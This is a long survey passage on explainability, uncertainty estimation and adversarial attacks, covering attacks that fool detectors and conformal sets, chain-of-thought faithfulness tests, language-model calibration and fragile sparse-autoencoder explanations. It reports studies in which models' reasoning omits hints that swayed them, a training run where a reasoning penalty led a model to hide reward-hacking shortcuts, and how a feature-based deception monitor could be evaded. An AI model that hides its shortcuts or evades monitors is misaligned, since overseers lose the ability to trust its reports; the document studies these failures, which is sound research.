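In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claims more thoroughly. They trained networks with three approximate methods, including dropout, and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Given enough time, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the exact distribution over parameters, so a failure is harder to blame on a poor approximation. However, it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand parameters.

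The first task was ordinary classification. On handwritten digits, a projected gradient descent attack lowered the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network from 99.3% to 0.6%. A comparable non-Bayesian network fell from 99.3% to 1.1%.

The second task was detecting attacks in a test set where half the inputs were clean and half were attacked. The system rejected the most uncertain inputs first, and the researchers averaged its accuracy on the remaining inputs over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores about 50%. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% and 87.5% as the worst and best possible scores, but these figures rely on accuracy changing linearly with the rejection rate. Calculating accuracy as a share of the remaining inputs gives limits of about 15% and 85%.

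The third task was detecting unfamiliar images, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. The attack made the network less uncertain about these images.

| Training data and method | Detecting attacks: label targeted | Detecting attacks: label, then uncertainty targeted | Unfamiliar images: no attack | Unfamiliar images: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
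| Digits, dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Clothing, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7% | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |

The scores for dropout are far below 50%, so the system mostly rejected clean inputs and kept attacked ones. Even attacks that targeted only the label had this effect. Projected gradient descent increases the loss, and the loss is highest when a network is confident in a wrong class, so a strong attack on the label also tends to reduce the network's uncertainty. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) had found a similar failure in Dirichlet-based models, which predict a distribution over class probabilities.

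Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed at detection. Their figures support this for the approximate methods, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network scored 60% on digits, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative there. On clothing, it did worse than random rejection.

### Errors in the earlier experiments

Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind the earlier claims. In the code from Carbone and colleagues, very large class scores caused numerical errors that set many gradients to zero. The attack then had no gradient to follow, so the network looked robust. The code also wrongly averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. It also mistakenly applied softmax twice when turning class scores into probabilities.

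In the original results, accuracy on digits attacked with projected gradient descent was 97.0% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% for an approximate method. Correcting the errors reduced accuracy to 2.2% and 0.1%. The code from Smith and Gal also applied softmax twice and cropped some test images wrongly. Once corrected, it detected adversarial inputs no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory about unlimited data but dispute that it explains how real networks behave. Later work has mostly built on their result. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attack on a Bayesian network trained on digits. The attack raised the network's uncertainty about digits and lowered it for images from another data set, nearly eliminating the difference between the two. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) treats robustness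 as something that training must add. It trains Bayesian networks to resist attacks and includes the two-stage attack from Feng and colleagues in its tests.

### Why a detector can be attacked

If $s(x)$ is a detector's suspicion score and the system rejects inputs above a threshold $\tau$, an attacker who knows about the detector looks for an $x'$ that satisfies

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad h(x')\ne y,\qquad s(x')\le\tau.$$

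The last condition makes the search harder, but the attacker can handle it like the others. If the score has useful gradients, the attacker adds it to the loss. Otherwise, the attacker can approximate the score or try many candidates. These methods apply in principle whether the score measures uncertainty or how unusual an explanation looks.

A perfect detector could be used to build a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts every clean input and rejects every misclassified input within $\varepsilon$ of a clean one. Given a clean image altered by at most $\varepsilon/2$, a program could search within another $\varepsilon/2$ for an image the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the clean image is within range. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one, so its predicted class is correct. The search would usually take far too long, but Feng and colleagues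 conclude from a result of this kind that claims about detectors deserve as much scrutiny as claims about robust classifiers.

### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing the predicted label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty estimate, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. An underconfidence attack can make a working system useless by leading its operators to disregard its outputs.

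*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that moves correctly classified inputs towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified inputs away from it. A version of the attack works when the attacker can see only the predicted labels.

For example, a hospital might send every scan with confidence below 80% to a doctor. If the model classifies one scan correctly with 95% confidence and another incorrectly with 60% confidence, the doctor reviews only the second. If an attack changes these confidence scores to 70% and 90%, the doctor reviews only the first, and the hospital accepts the wrong prediction without review. The attack does not change the model's accuracy, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it.

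Explanations can help attackers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Newen (2025) used them to design attacks that target a network's certainty, aiming to evade detectors that rely on confidence.

### Attacks Meet Interpretability

An early detector based on explanations was AmI, from Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. It checks whether a face recognition network relies on features that people can recognise, such as eyes and noses:

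1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and note which neurons change.
2. Copy the original nose onto other faces, and note which neurons stay nearly the same.
3. Treat the neurons in both groups as the ones that represent the nose, and repeat the process for other parts of the face.
4. Make a copy of the network in which these neurons are stronger and the others weaker.
5. Flag any photograph that the two networks identify as different people.

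Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples on average across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% with an attack that was not designed to evade it. Carlini repeatedly chose a random wrong identity and made an adversarial example for the original network until AmI accepted one. This took a median of 25 attempts.

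The two detection rates are compatible. If each attempt has the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have caught roughly 97% of individual attempts. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can test examples privately and submit only one that passes. Carlini expected an attack designed to evade the detector to take less effort.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found that AmI's results depend on a poorly documented setting that controls how much it strengthens the chosen neurons. With the default value, AmI detected 19% of examples from one attack, compared with the published 97%. Ma and Ye could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different value for most kinds of attack. A defender could not do this without knowing which attack to expect.

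With a stronger setting, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the network in a rerun of Carlini's attack. However, it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered images that the network still identified correctly. A detector that flags so many correctly identified images is of little practical use, although the rate might be lower for unaltered photographs.

### Newer detectors

PASA (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to an input and measures how much the class scores and the integrated-gradients attribution change. It flags the input if these changes are unusual for an ordinary image. Unlike many earlier detectors, it needs no adversarial examples for training. The table shows the share of attacks it detected at a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary images. Both attacks changed each pixel value by up to 8/255.

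| Network | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 12.8% |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 98.8% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 3.9% | 99.1% |

A detector with such uneven results is hard to rely on when the attack is unknown. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. According to its paper, PASA remains competitive against an attacker who knows how it works.

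Some recent detectors score much higher against standard attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses patterns of SHAP values to detect attacks on a system that monitors network traffic, with about 99% accuracy against three standard attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.88 to 0.98 for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. This score is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. All these attacks, like the seven in AmI's original evaluation, were designed to fool only the classifier, so the results do not show how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

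Tests against informed attackers are becoming more common for detectors that do not use explanations. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) flags images on which two models give inconsistent outputs. Detection became less accurate as the researchers put more weight in the attack on keeping the outputs consistent, but the score was still 0.95 at the strongest setting shown. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors for use on other networks, also includes attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. These tests are more informative than tests with standard attacks, but a better attack could still succeed.

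### Whether a person would notice

A person who sees the input, the prediction and the explanation might catch an attack that software misses. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) argue that this depends on the person's expertise and on how ambiguous the case is. Someone who knows the right answer will notice a wrong label regardless of the explanation. To mislead an expert, an attacker needs an ambiguous case, such as a photograph of two objects in which the prediction and the explanation both point to the less important one. A novice may accept almost any prediction and explanation. The explanation doesn't help if the system acts before anyone can intervene.

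An attack can be easier to notice when it also has to keep the explanation plausible. In a survey in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), people were close to chance at telling whether an ordinary attack had altered an image. They did significantly better when the attack also had to keep the explanation consistent with the wrong label, because this required larger changes to the image.

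Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a classifier had given to a photograph. Some of the photographs, though unaltered, were of a kind that often misleads classifiers. According to the study's statistical model, a typical participant without explanations predicted the classifier's errors on these photographs 26% of the time, because people tended to assume that it would be right. Saliency maps raised this to 49%, which is no better than guessing. For ordinary photographs that the classifier got right, the maps lowered the rate of correct predictions from 97% to 95%. The maps made people less likely to assume that the classifier was right, but did not enable them to identify its errors reliably. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional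 Neural Networks*, similarly found that saliency maps helped people very little in predicting a network's output for new images.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), some participants saw only the part of an adversarial image that explained the prediction. For some images, people accepted the wrong label when shown this part but mostly rejected it when shown the whole image. The paper describes explanations as reducing the impact of misclassifications, but a more convincing wrong label makes an attack harder for a person to catch.

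Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people answers to 40 questions with written explanations from a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation, and their average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. In about 20% of cases, they said they had relied on their own knowledge, and their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Participants chose which to rely on, so the difference may partly reflect easier questions. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer needs independent knowledge of the answer to catch an error.

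### Conformal sets that allow for attacks

Robust conformal prediction returns a set of labels large enough to allow for any attack up to a stated size, rather than trying to detect attacks. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that, with ordinary conformal prediction, imperceptible changes to the inputs can drastically reduce how often the set contains the true label.

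Let $s(x,y)$ be the conformal score, which is high when the model gives label $y$ a low probability, and let $q$ be the threshold from the reserved examples. The robust method replaces the score with a lower bound on its value anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the input, which *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calls a conservative score:

$$\underline{s}(\tilde x,y)\ \le\ \min_{\lVert x'-\tilde x\rVert\le\varepsilon}s(x',y),\qquad \text{robust set}=\{y:\underline{s}(\tilde x,y)\le q\}$$

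If an attacker changes $x$ to $\tilde x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is among the inputs over which the minimum is taken. The conservative score at $\tilde x$ is therefore no higher than the ordinary score at $x$, so every label in the ordinary set for $x$ is also in the robust set for $\tilde x$. If ordinary sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on clean inputs, robust sets also contain it at least 90% of the time under any attack within $\varepsilon$, even if the attacker knows the method. As before, this guarantee holds only on average.

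Using conservative scores makes the prediction sets larger. Suppose a model gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox. If each label's score is one minus its probability, the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, the ordinary set contains only "cat". If an attack could change any score by up to 0.1, the conservative scores are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the set contains "cat" and "dog". If an attack could change any score by up to 0.2, the set contains all three labels, so the guarantee still holds but the set provides no information.

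Smaller sets therefore require tighter bounds or a model whose scores change less under attack. One way to get a bound is to limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. If the score changes by at most 0.4 per unit of distance and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, subtracting 0.1 from the score is enough. Another way is randomized smoothing, which Gendler and colleagues used in an early version of the method in 2022. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yan and colleagues later got much smaller sets by transforming the scores after training or by training the model for this purpose. Smoothing usually requires many noisy copies of each input, but the method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one.

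The guarantee covers whether the set contains the true label, not how large the set is. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes conformal sets as large as possible. An attacker who cannot remove the true label from a robust set may still be able to add enough other labels to make it useless.

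## Stated reasons and stated confidence of language models

A language model can explain its answer in words and state how sure it is. The same network produces the answer, the explanation and the confidence, and training shapes all three. A fluent explanation therefore needs the same scrutiny as a saliency map, and stated confidence is useful only if the model is calibrated.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Reasoning models are models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought.

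### The hint test

It is usually impossible to know the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers plant one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a professor favours B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to B.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

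$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers changed to the hinted option}}$$

If a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 cases, so a model that mentioned every hint, including those with no effect, would score 100%.

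Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

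These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chua and Evans (2025) also tested DeepSeek-R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, so there are several results for models with that name.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Hints | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Six types | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Cues in the prompt | 59% |
| Young, one AI judge | Six types, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
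| Young, keywords and then three AI judges | The same | 94.8% |

The last two rows describe the same responses. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, while the single judge accepts only reasoning that depends on it. For hints that cite a professor, the faithfulness rate across all models was 97.3% by the first standard and 53.9% by the second. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then presents an unrelated argument passes only the first. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the hint's wording and the definition of acknowledgement. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) shows that the position of the cue also matters.

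Comparisons within one study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young found a lower rate for hints based on the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) than for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

Final answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning before them. In a keyword count by Young, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

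### Omitted causes and unused steps

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Suppose a hint leads a model to look for arguments for option B, and it finds one that determines its answer. The written argument is then a real cause of the answer, although the reader does not learn why the model considered it. This argument does not apply to reasoning that denies the hint's influence. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint but gave the answer it suggested.

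Researchers can also alter a model's written steps to test whether it uses them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning for mathematical problems and tested 13 models. Errors in the mathematics lowered the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, while superfluous steps lowered it by at most 6%. Small models therefore relied on the content of the steps. Large models lost much less accuracy. They may have noticed and corrected the errors, or worked out the answer without using the written steps. The reasoning would be more trustworthy in the first case than in the second, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

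Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, contradicting themselves, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers suspect that a bias towards "yes" determined the answers. The highest rate of such contradictions among production models was 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. These rates are far lower than one might expect from the hint test, partly because this test detects only biases strong enough to cause contradictions.

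### A penalty on written reasoning

If models' explanations leave out important causes, developers might try to train the explanations directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that illustrates the danger. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

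Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure concerns vocabulary and overstates how many shortcuts disappeared from the reasoning. At the end of the run, 63.6% of shortcuts were still mentioned in the reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number not mentioned roughly quadrupled.

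A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, and training favoured the latter because shortcuts still earned reward. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from a single small run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

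The same problem arises with saliency maps. Heo and colleagues changed a network's saliency maps by fine-tuning it, and the network kept nearly all its accuracy. Training on an explanation rewards whatever makes the explanation score well, whether or not it is faithful. But a model's reasoning can be unfaithful even without such training. When the Anthropic researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for following hints, the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

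### Token probabilities, repeated answers and stated percentages

The most direct of the three common ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to use the probability it assigns to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that these probabilities were very well calibrated before the model's final stages of training, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on a set of exam questions. After those stages, the gap was 7.4 points.

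Token probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" have separate probabilities although they mean the same thing. When a reasoning model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the final answer letter may be close to 100% because the model has already stated it in its reasoning.

These probabilities also respond to worthless evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small open models hints attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint and $p'$ its probability with it, then on average

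$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}\approx\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is roughly constant for a given kind of hint. With $\beta=2$, a probability of 5% rises to 28%, and one of 50% rises to 88%. The shift persisted even when the prompt declared the source inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If $p(C)$ is the share of the probability in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

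$$-\sum_C p(C)\log_2 p(C).$$

If seven of ten answers name Canberra in different words and three name Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten name Canberra, the entropy is zero, even if the wording differs. The method detects answers that vary at random but misses an error that the model repeats every time.

The share of answers in the largest group can serve as a probability, unlike entropy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this share was well calibrated for models trained only to predict text, but that reinforcement learning and written reasoning both made the calibration worse. To see why reward can do this, suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B the other 30%. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is calibrated, but it is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always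 answering A raises that to 70%, so training for correct answers favours giving A every time, which looks like 100% confidence.

The user can also simply ask for a percentage. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, present Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which models state their confidence. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Results from May 2026, collected in an encyclopaedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, show large errors:

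| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

Much of the difference in calibration error between models may come from accuracy rather than stated confidence. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro and Nova Pro could both have stated an average confidence of about 80%. The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident, because the benchmark's creators kept questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly. If a calibrated model is 90% sure of 1,000 answers, about 100 will be wrong, and a test made up of only those 100 questions would give a calibration error of 90%. This affects newer models less because they were not used to select the questions.

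### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partly correct answers}+\text{declined questions}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54, so its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Both give six wrong answers, but the second has a lower rate because it declines far more often when it lacks the right answer.

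In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the firm's overall ranking partly to less hallucination. A low rate is valuable when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but it does not show that a model is well calibrated, because the test does not compare how confident the model is with how often it is right.

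### Consistency across repeated and altered questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures robustness with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which names, layout or other details vary but the task stays the same. The correct answer may change between versions, so a model that gives the same answer to every version does not necessarily pass.

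Each model answered every question six times. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is $\binom{c_j}{4}/\binom{6}{4}$. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's score:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is a strict measure. One wrong answer in six lowers a question's value from 1 to 1/3, and a question the model always gets wrong reduces the family's score to zero.

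| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
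| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong. A single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

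GPT-6.2 Astra's results also show a limit of measuring confidence by agreement. It failed about 2% of questions on nearly every try, and only about 0.4% on some tries but not others. If it gave the same wrong answer to a question each time, its semantic entropy would be zero and it would appear certain. The model was also the most consistent in this test but had the highest guessing rate of the four models above, so consistency on easy questions is no evidence that a model will decline hard ones.

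Rewording a question exposes some errors that repeating it does not. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had errors on only one of the four versions. The failures were not purely random, however, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version in one family about spatial relationships.

Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its family score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. Visual errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. If a model has misjudged a picture, further written reasoning may build on the mistake.

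Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a slip in a simple text procedure, mostly among small models. In 42 of these, the model's written steps reached the correct result but its final answer was different. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count expressions of doubt in correct answers, so a higher rate may reflect either better awareness of errors or a generally more cautious style.

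### Explanations from internal features

Since written reasoning can omit causes, researchers also look for explanations inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features influenced the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a user asked for five times the cosine of a large number and suggested the answer was 4. In its written reasoning, the model presented 0.8 as the calculated cosine, but the internal trace indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by five. This is direct evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but the researchers report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

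Internal explanations can be fragile too. Many rely on dictionaries of features learned by sparse autoencoders. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small prompt changes that would alter which features appeared active. In most of the settings they tested, they could manipulate the features without notably affecting the language model's own activations.

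The cause may resemble the earlier example of the maximum of two numbers. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features, and two candidates for the last place have strengths of 1.01 and 1.00. A tiny change in the activations can reverse their order, so that one label replaces the other in the explanation. The language model does not use the autoencoder to compute its answer, so its output can stay the same. A monitor that checks for a particular feature, such as one labelled "deception", could therefore miss it after a change in wording that has little effect on the model.

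The dictionary also varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting values. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The language model was the same each time, so this variation comes entirely from the explanation method. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still describe something real, but repeating the training is an easy way to identify which explanations depend on the random starting values.

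## What explanations can show about a model's reliability

People who cite explanations as evidence that a model is reliable usually rely on four premises:

1. The explanation describes what the model really computes.
2. It shows that the model had a good reason for its prediction.
3. The cases inspected are representative of those the model will meet in use.
4. The person inspecting them can tell a good reason from a bad one.

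For example, a hospital might see that saliency maps for 50 chest X-rays all highlight the lungs and conclude that the model is reliable. This conclusion could be wrong even if all four premises were true, because a model can rely on the right part of the lung and still misjudge what is there. The premises would at most make good performance more likely, and there is evidence against each of them.

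### Different models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues give the strongest theoretical result against the first premise in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They prove that attributions from any complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for answering definite questions about a model, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. Complete attributions, as before, add up to the change in score from the baseline. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

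A case with one feature shows why. Take the baseline 0, the input 1 and the models

$$f(x)=10x(x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=-10x(x-1).$$

Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and at the input, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 0 in both. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of +10 and $g$ has a slope of −10. Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the score of $f$ by 1.1 and lowers the score of $g$ by 1.1.

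A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart. If the user answers "the score rises" with probability $q$, the answer is right with probability $q$ for $f$ and $1-q$ for $g$, so the user's average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. A non-zero attribution doesn't help either. Adding $3x$ to both models gives each an attribution of 3, but the slopes are then +13 and −7. The argument extends to many features because attributions are linear in the model, so adding one of these curves to a larger model changes its slope but not its attributions.

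The theorem assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include curves like these, which is easily true of neural networks. It also assumes that the question concerns a smaller region than the one the baseline covers, so that the model's behaviour elsewhere can cancel out its behaviour near the input. If the question is how the score at 1 differs from the score at 0, the attribution gives the exact difference. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and in this example they give the correct slopes.

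Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients often performed close to random guessing on practical questions about trained networks, so the problem extends beyond specially constructed functions. An average-case version of the theorem shows that attributions have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, although any such average depends on the models included.

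### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out whether raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the score, a user can compare the scores at the two points. This takes two queries and gives the right answer for both models.

Answering a question about a whole region of inputs takes more queries. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a higher income improves every applicant's score. It can draw random applicants, raise each one's income and count how often the score falls. If the score falls for at least 5% of applicants, 59 random draws have at least a 95% chance of including one of them.

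This method can miss rare exceptions, and its results depend on how the lender samples applicants. Raising income while holding everything else fixed can also create unrealistic applicants, which gives the model's owner the same opportunity to conceal bias as LIME and SHAP do. But the test has a clear meaning and a calculable error rate.

### Whether worst-case models matter

In the Mindful Modeler blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, the statistician Christoph Molnar objects to this kind of criticism because a method can mislead in some scenarios without doing more harm than good. SHAP gives sensible results on simple models. For a linear model, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's value, minus the average of that product. For an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, plotting the SHAP values of many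 cases reproduces the curves. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model.

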